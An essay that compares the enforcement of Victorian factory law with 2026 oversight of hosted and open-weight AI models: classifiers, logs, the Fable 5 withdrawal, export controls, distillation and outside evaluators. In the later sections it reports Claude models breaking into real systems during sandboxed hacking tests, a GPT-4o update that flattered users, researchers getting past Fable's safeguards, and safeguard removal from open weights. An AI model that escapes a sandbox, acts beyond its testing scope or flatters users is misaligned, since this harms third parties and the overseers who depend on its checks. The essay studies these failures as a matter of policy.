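Horner drafted the next major Act, which Parliament passed in 1844. It took away the inspectors' power to make rules and try cases, but let superintendents, now called sub-inspectors, enter the whole mill. Owners had to fence dangerous machinery, a requirement Sirrs mentions in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (2016) as an early example of safety law. The Act also lowered the minimum working age to eight, but most children under 13 became half-timers, who could work six and a half hours a day if they also spent three hours at school.

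### Lights in the window

Mills could run for longer than children could legally work, so an inspector who saw that a mill was running still could not tell how long a particular child had worked. An inspector quoted in *Factory Acts* said of the mill's hours and the individual's that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says inspectors found it practically impossible to check how long any one child stayed at work. Some owners made it harder still by giving protected workers split shifts, an arrangement known as false relays.

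Parliament solved this by fixing the time of day as well as the number of hours. An Act of 1850 gave women and young people a standard working day, and another did the same for children in 1853. An inspector could then prove a violation by finding any of them at work outside those times. Some campaigners had wanted to restrict the running of the engine itself, which would have been even easier to check. The state could use such methods only because owners had already gathered people around one engine and made them keep common hours.

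Handloom weavers had no common hours, and their children might work 15 or 16 hours on a Friday. One witness in 1816 said he knew of no factory as damp or badly ventilated as the weavers' cellars. Tuttle cites the historian Ivy Pinchbeck, who held that hours and conditions in the older domestic industries had been as bad as in the factories. Hutchins and Harrison think the mills attracted more attention because they "stood more in the light of day". Mill owners had some reason to complain that Parliament was regulating them first because it could see them.

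### Workshops and home workers

The law spread from textile mills to related trades such as printing, bleaching and dyeing cloth, and in 1864 to potteries. Two Acts of 1867 extended it to much of the rest of manufacturing and divided the inspection work mainly by size. Factory inspectors took the larger works, generally those with at least 50 people. Local sanitary authorities were supposed to inspect the smaller workshops but largely failed to, so in 1871 Parliament gave that job to the factory inspectors too. A further Act of 1878 brought almost all manufacturing within the law, according to Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

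| Year | Who or what the law newly covered | How the state checked |
|---|---|---|
| **1802** | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | Visitors appointed by magistrates |
| **1819** | Other children in cotton mills | Magistrates and informers |
| **1833** | People under 18 in most powered textile mills | Four paid inspectors |
| **1867** | Larger works and small workshops in most other trades | Factory inspectors and, until 1871, local authorities |
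| **1891** | Outworkers' names and addresses | Lists kept by employers |
| **1909** | Pay in four badly paid trades, including work done at home | Minimum rates set by trade boards |

Home work was harder to regulate because inspectors did not know where it was happening. From 1891 employers in certain trades had to keep lists of their outworkers, which gave inspectors addresses to visit. But an inspector who called at a worker's home still could not tell how long she had sewn the day before.

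The Trade Boards Act of 1909 avoided this difficulty by regulating pay instead of hours. Boards of employers, workers and some independent members set minimum rates in four trades, including tailoring and chain-making. Officials could check these rates against what an employer had paid for each piece, without watching anyone work. The state now relied on output and pay records for home workers, much as putting-out merchants had always done.

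This came very late. In a 1910 preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book, the social reformer Sidney Webb compared London's needlework and cheap furniture trades with the Lancashire cotton trade of 1802. Politics must explain some of the delay, since a parliamentary committee had described these conditions twenty years earlier, but the difficulty of inspecting thousands of homes must have contributed.

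### Did the law reduce child labour?

The economist Clark Nardinelli denies that the Factory Acts caused the long-term decline in child labour. He argues that better technology reduced employers' demand for children and that rising incomes made parents less willing to send them to work (Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). In *Child labor and the division of labor*, Galbi (1997) also finds that the share of children in cotton mills fell significantly before the law became effective.

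Nardinelli's figures for later years come from the factory inspectors. Children under 13 made up 15.9% of textile factory workers in 1835, 7.9% in 1838 and 6.8% in 1850. Their number fell from 56,000 to 33,000 between 1835 and 1838. The sudden fall looks like an effect of the Act, because inspectors began enforcing it only after the 1835 count, as Nardinelli notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). But he finds that child labour in textile factories rose again between 1860 and the 1880s, which fits his view that the law did not determine the long-term trend.

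*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) doubts that the fall after 1835 was as large as these figures suggest. The paper takes the names of half-timers from the records of two big cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, and looks for the same children in the 1851 census, which gave an occupation for only about two thirds of them. Multiplying the census figure for cotton by 3/2 gives about 58,000 children aged 8 to 12 in textiles in England and Wales, slightly more than the 56,000 that inspectors had counted in 1835.

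The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the census also included children who did textile work outside factories. The industry had also grown, so the same number of children would have been a smaller share of its workers. The Strutt mills' records avoid both problems.

| Strutt mills | 1838 | 1841 | 1844 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers under 13** | 17.9% | 22.0% | 11.5% |
| **All workers** | 1,187 | 1,173 | 1,059 |

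Children's share of the workforce rose for several years while inspectors were enforcing the 1833 Act, and the biggest fall in their number came after 1860. Quarry Bank had 36 half-timers among its 406 workers in 1851. These mills were unusually large, and neither set of records shows what happened before 1838, but the records suggest that the Act had not driven children out of well-organised factories.

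However, the Acts of 1833 and 1844 mainly aimed to shorten the hours of children over the minimum age, not to remove them from the mills. A child who worked six and a half hours and went to school still counted as a child worker. You and Tertzakian could trace these children only because both firms had kept the age certificates and school attendance records that the law required. The inspectors may have achieved more on hours and schooling than one would infer from the number of working children.

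### Counting convictions

Historians also disagree about how well the inspectors enforced the law. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that magistrates were much more willing to convict than Horner's complaints suggest, citing the record of prosecutions from 1833 to 1855, most of which ended in conviction. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn, who had studied the enforcement of safety rules between 1844 and 1865, put more weight on how seldom inspectors went to court when they had so many mills to cover. Bartrip challenged Peacock's conclusion in *Success or failure?* (1985), and Peacock replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985).

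These two kinds of evidence do not contradict each other. Suppose 100 owners break the law. An inspector prosecutes the ten he has the best evidence against and wins eight cases. His conviction rate is 80%, but 92 owners go unpunished. Some of them may start obeying the law after a warning, which would not appear in either figure.

A conviction also doesn't show how large the fine was. The Ashworth case of 1837 counts as a success for Horner, although the penalty was trivial. An official list of prosecutions at The National Archives shows that inspectors settled for less than a conviction. They withdrew one case after the owner paid the costs, and dropped one of two charges against a Burnley man partly because trade was bad.

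In a January 1839 report reproduced on The Peel Web, Horner wrote that most mills fairly observed the main provisions but that he had needed to prosecute many others. Magistrates were still a problem ten years later, when he complained that they had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. By 1894 they were dismissing just 75 of 3,220 Factory Act cases, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The law was clearly enforceable by then, but that is little help in judging whether it was enforceable in the 1830s.

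### Did steam mills want the law?

In *Factory Regulation* (1977), the economist Howard Marvel argued that owners of large steam-powered mills favoured the 1833 Act because it hurt their water-powered rivals. Water mills stopped during droughts and floods and made up the time with very long days, so a limit on hours was harder on them than on steam mills. They also relied more on child labour. Nardinelli estimates that in 1835 children were at least 21% of the workforce in water mills, compared with at most 14% in steam mills.

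A firm can gain from a law that raises its own costs if the law raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose the Act adds a shilling a week to the cost of employing each child, and two mills have 200 workers each. By Nardinelli's percentages, the water mill employs 42 children and pays an extra 42 shillings a week, while the steam mill employs 28 and pays an extra 28. If a higher yarn price brings each mill another 35 shillings a week, the steam mill gains 7 shillings and the water mill loses 7.

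Some large owners wanted the law to restrain their competitors. The 1831 Act made an owner whose machinery had run at night prove that he had not employed anyone under age. Hutchins and Harrison say that larger manufacturers asked for this rule because they were ready to accept a 12-hour day and wanted to stop smaller neighbours from working longer.

But an owner could support such a law without wanting to ruin anyone. The physician Turner Thackrah described in 1831 how one manufacturer had cut the dinner break by five minutes and others had followed, until none of them could restore the time without losing money. An owner who wanted shorter hours would have needed a law that bound his competitors too, just as worsted manufacturers had needed a law to make everyone pay for inspectors.

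The Act also counts against Marvel's argument because it made concessions to water mills. They could run three extra hours a week to make up for time lost to drought or flood, within six months of losing it. The concession was limited, since a mill that had lost 30 hours would have needed ten weeks to recover them, but a law meant to destroy water mills is unlikely to have included it. Also, small mills and water mills were already losing to their competitors by 1833, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, so steam-mill owners had less need of Parliament's help.

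Manufacturers generally did not welcome regulation. Before the 1833 Act, they strongly opposed a bill for a ten-hour day, and in 1836 they pressed the government to weaken the Act. Some may have accepted the Act only because it was milder than the ten-hour bill.

Size may have mattered more than the source of power. Quarry Bank relied heavily on a huge water wheel, yet it went on employing children under the new rules. You and Tertzakian suggest that large firms could more easily pay for schools and organise children into shifts. If so, the law favoured big mills over small ones, but this doesn't show that the big mills' owners designed it for that purpose.

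The owners' influence on later rules is easier to demonstrate. In 1855 a group of them formed an association to resist the inspectors, with Henry Ashworth as president, and petitioned the Home Secretary to remove Horner. He kept his job but was reprimanded and asked to moderate his reports. The association had more success with the law on dangerous machinery, which Parliament relaxed in 1856. Concentration had made public inspection practical, because an inspector could find the mills and see when they were running. It also gave large owners more influence over the rules, because they were few enough to organise and had the money to do it.

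## Hosted AI models: what the provider can see and stop

The provider of a hosted model can supervise how customers use it and can withdraw it from all of them at once. How well this works depends on what the provider notices and who can overrule its decisions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer pays to use Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and asks it to find a bug in some software. Anthropic can first act when she opens her account, by checking her details and refusing to serve her if it chooses. Even with these checks, Anthropic could not reliably tell in June 2026 which of its users were American.

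When she sends her request, smaller AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of a dangerous task and block it if they find any. Otherwise it reaches the model, which may still decline, because Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous work. Classifiers can also stop a harmful answer before it reaches her. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user gets a notice.

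Anthropic also keeps a record of the exchange, which lets it look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as several accounts working on the same target. If it finds misuse, it can suspend the accounts. It can also retrain a classifier, or update or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every customer because none of them has their own copy of it.

The provider cannot see what users do with an answer. A list of faults in a program, for example, is equally useful for repairing it and for attacking it. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

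In a made-up example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will refuse about 10,000 innocent requests, so fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks is harmful. If Anthropic widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99 but wrongly blocks 3%, it stops four more harmful requests and refuses about 20,000 more innocent ones.

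### A spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the logs were useful. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

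Anthropic concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

If the group had run a model on its own computers, no provider would have had these records. But some of the attacks succeeded, so neither the classifiers nor the model's training stopped the group in time. Most of the benefit came from reviewing activity across accounts after the model had answered.

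Anthropic did not say what share of such campaigns it catches, or how many innocent customers the same methods flag. A provider's count of banned accounts, like the number of convictions among Yorkshire's spinners, measures policing rather than the amount of misuse. Fifty banned groups could be 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. A provider cannot count the misuse it missed, but it could hire people to stage misuse, then publish the proportion it caught.

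Gaps in the classifiers can also last a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a classifier gap that had lasted eleven months. Misuse figures from those months could have been low simply because misuse went undetected.

### Watching the model

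A model that carries out long tasks can also do things that no user asked for. To catch this, a provider has to monitor the model's own actions, including during tests and internal work that involve no customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers reviewing logs afterwards and blocking actions as they happen, for example by running the model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems.

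Sandboxes can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models online.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August 2026, only because they were gathering records for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, so the company had the evidence for about seven months before noticing it.

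It then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No group of human readers could have covered so much, but Claude was reviewing models from its own family. The scan would also have missed misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

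### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

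The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | General release | Selected partners |
| **12 June** | No customers | No customers |
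| **26 June** | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| **1 July** | General access restored | Access restored, with talks continuing on 30 June about which partners to include |

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor faults.

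Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same faults. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the report is right, the order removed a widely used product while the ability that had worried the government remained available in other models.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious failures of its safeguards quickly. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

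### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

He cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That power is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians.

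A more basic question is whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably qualify, but Fable's users only sent text and got text back.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

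Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government might argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, since a person who asks it enough questions can use the answers to train another model. The essay says this argument would probably fail. Export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it.

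Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyber weapon. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not be trusted to block them, which was the point in dispute.

On 18 June members of Congress asked in a letter whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

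### Power over one company

The withdrawal shows that recall works. A model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was gone within hours, and nobody had to collect copies. Recall can also be crude. The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too, as did the organisations using Mythos to protect their systems.

The same concentration gave the government unusual power over Anthropic. Lutnick sent a private letter to a single company, whereas factory inspectors enforced a published Act against every mill owner it covered. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had named it a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected that politics had influenced the choice of Anthropic.

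Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode turned a voluntary framework into licensing in practice. That seems right, because on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, having just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

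### What customers give up

Anthropic requires Fable's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards. A law firm's or hospital's confidential material therefore sits on another company's computers for a month. Anthropic says the rule causes real difficulties with its customers. The spying case shows why a provider wants such records. The provider has to keep every customer's records because it doesn't know beforehand which ones will matter.

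Customers also have no say in where the provider sets the safety margin. When Fable returned in July, its new classifier refused routine programming requests more often because of a technique that Anthropic itself considered nearly harmless. To customers, these refusals were arbitrary, even if the company had a sensible reason for them. The notice and the substitute model help, but not if the customer needed the better model.

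The withdrawal also made it obvious that customers depend on the provider. A business that had built its work around Fable lost access on a Friday evening, with no warning and no date for getting it back. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping a second provider ready, though another American company could receive the same kind of letter.

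### Copies and resold accounts

Hosting keeps the weights private, but the provider still has to sell the model's answers, and others can use those answers to copy the model through distillation. They send the hosted model a huge number of questions and train another model to answer in the same way. The copy may be worse than the original, but its owner avoids much of the work of developing the original's abilities, and the first provider cannot see or stop what people do with the copy.

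In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic based these attributions on its own records, which outsiders cannot check. The totals also don't show how much of the three companies' progress came from Claude, since the companies also do their own research.

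If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which an ordinary programmer might also reach. A limit on each account would therefore have caught many honest customers and perhaps few of the copiers. The provider has to compare accounts instead, which requires keeping more logs and reading them more closely. Protecting the model from copying therefore further reduces customers' privacy.

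Resale also weakens the account checks. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the companies got access through resellers. The provider then knows the reseller's details but not the user's. If it bans the account, it may cut off copiers, criminals and people who only wanted a lower price, and the reseller can try to open another account.

Even with these leaks, hosting gives the provider some protection. A distiller has to buy answers a few at a time and risks being caught, whereas someone who obtained the weights would have the whole model at once.

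### Who checks the provider

Nearly everything known about how well providers monitor their models comes from the providers. In 2026 some of them began letting outsiders look more closely.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

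These reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, though it did neither. The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Six people have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can require some redactions.

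METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under the new terms, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

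METR has disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no, a month before the new arrangement began. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. METR's criticisms since then suggest that these ties have not silenced it. They do not answer his point about authority, because METR can publish a warning but cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release.

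OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with a pilot scheme. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their agreements with OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.

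| | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's October review of Anthropic** | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| **METR inside Anthropic** | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can redact, and METR can say so |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays, but Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
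| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal tests | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| **METR and Goodfire at OpenAI** | An agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but also says the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September.

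Under the accord, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors must apply.

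## Open-weight AI models: oversight after release

METR can criticise how Anthropic monitors its models because Anthropic runs them and keeps the records. No single company has such records for an open-weight model. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and the model is within one generation of the best American models by independent measures.

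### What Moonshot gave away

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model eleven days before publishing its weights. During that time it had the same powers over K3 that Anthropic has over Fable, including logging requests, changing safeguards and withdrawing the model. Now whoever runs a copy controls its logging and safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model because nobody can recall every copy.

| | Fable 5 | K3 from a hosting company | K3 on the user's own computers |
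|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can read the requests** | Anthropic | The hosting company | Only the user |
| **Who can change the safeguards** | Anthropic | The hosting company | The user |
| **Who can cut off a user** | Anthropic | The hosting company, for its own customers | Nobody |
| **Who can withdraw the model everywhere** | Anthropic | Nobody | Nobody |

The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are 2.8 trillion numbers, stored in 1.56 terabytes of files on Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence gives Moonshot some control over large hosting companies. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to watch for misuse, but the clause is about revenue, and it doesn't cover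 people who run K3 for themselves.

Users gain a good deal when a model's weights are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue. Fable's customers had none of these advantages in June. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and, Lawfare reports, marketed it by promising access without borders.

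However, users who download a model also keep any faults it has. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. It could only have published a better version and hoped that people would switch.

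Safeguards are also less dependable after a model's weights are published. Moonshot can train K3 to refuse dangerous requests and can supply classifiers to run alongside it, but anyone with the weights can remove these protections. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

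### Who can still act

Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for whatever they control. He says people debating open-weight models treat the decision to publish as the only one that matters. A model can write a command to delete a database, but the command does nothing unless somebody has connected the model to the database and given it permission.

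Moonshot controls how it trains and tests K3 and whether it publishes the weights. Hugging Face decides what to say about a model's origin, which security checks to run on the files, and who may download them. A company that builds K3 into a product chooses what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the product logs. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

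Buytaert compares this with road safety. The US government sets standards for cars, and drivers must pass a test. States license bars, and many make a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented the harm.

Holding hosts, product builders and users responsible works well for accidents. If a company lets a customer-service program read every customer's file, the company is plainly at fault, whichever model it used. This approach works less well for deliberate attacks, because the attacker may be the host, the product builder and the user. He is certainly responsible, but that matters only if somebody catches him. Hugging Face could remove K3 from its site, which would make the model harder to find, but it couldn't delete the copies people already have.

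### Renting the computers

Few people could run K3 at home. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of the model in memory. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most users will therefore rent computers, so the companies that own those computers could do some of the supervising that Moonshot can no longer do.

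How much a hosting company can oversee the use of an open-weight model depends on what the company rents out. On the day Moonshot published the weights of K3, seven companies were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A company that sells access receives every request, so it could run classifiers, keep logs and ban customers, as Anthropic does. But a customer it turns away can try the other hosts.

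Other users rent the machines and install K3 themselves. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not what they ask the model to do. It can cut off a customer after a complaint, but is unlikely to notice misuse without one.

American governments have so far shown more interest in who rents AI chips than in what customers run on them. The Biden administration proposed that cloud companies report some AI training by foreign customers, but the rule never took effect. A rule on Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries did take effect, on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says it wants to stop people using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

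According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the speed of all the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

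Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies stays below the threshold, but two linked centres that each rent out 400 exceed it. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, but not which models those customers run. It may make it harder for Moonshot to train K3's successor, but it doesn't stop a criminal in Europe from renting enough chips to run K3 itself. It also formally abolished a January 2025 control on exporting model weights. That control had exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

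Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one for large models, because copying the files costs almost nothing while running a very large model takes expensive equipment. Chips are not a chokepoint for small models. Hedlin (2026) mentions in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models can run on a personal device. People can use those without renting equipment.

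### Cheap models and stolen keys

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed hacking programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Security staff originally designed these programs to test their own defences, but attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models without permission.

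The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route, so its report doesn't show that open models are the bigger problem. Criminals also steal access to hosted models. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model and charge it to somebody's account.

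Attackers can use a hosted model with a stolen key or run an open model on their own computers, so stopping one would push some of them to the other. But a provider that discovers a stolen key can cancel it and search its records for other victims. An attacker running an open model is as hard to supervise as the home workers whom factory inspectors could not find.

The NCSC's report was otherwise fairly reassuring. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. They worked faster and more cheaply, but also noisily, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. That is good news for organisations that keep their software up to date, but many don't, and the NCSC also reported that AI lets attackers find an organisation's mistakes in minutes.

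### Four to seven months

The risk from open models also depends on how far they lag behind hosted ones in capability. A long lag gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of this lag for cyber attacks.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from tasks for people with some technical background (18 tasks) to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience (eight tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for a closed (hosted) model that had done about as well, and counted the months between the two releases.

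AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. It ran each model about ten times and compared how far they got.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Matched the best closed models from 4 months earlier | Matched a closed model from just under 7 months earlier |
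| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | Matched a closed model from 5 months earlier | Did worse than a second-rank closed model from 7 months earlier |

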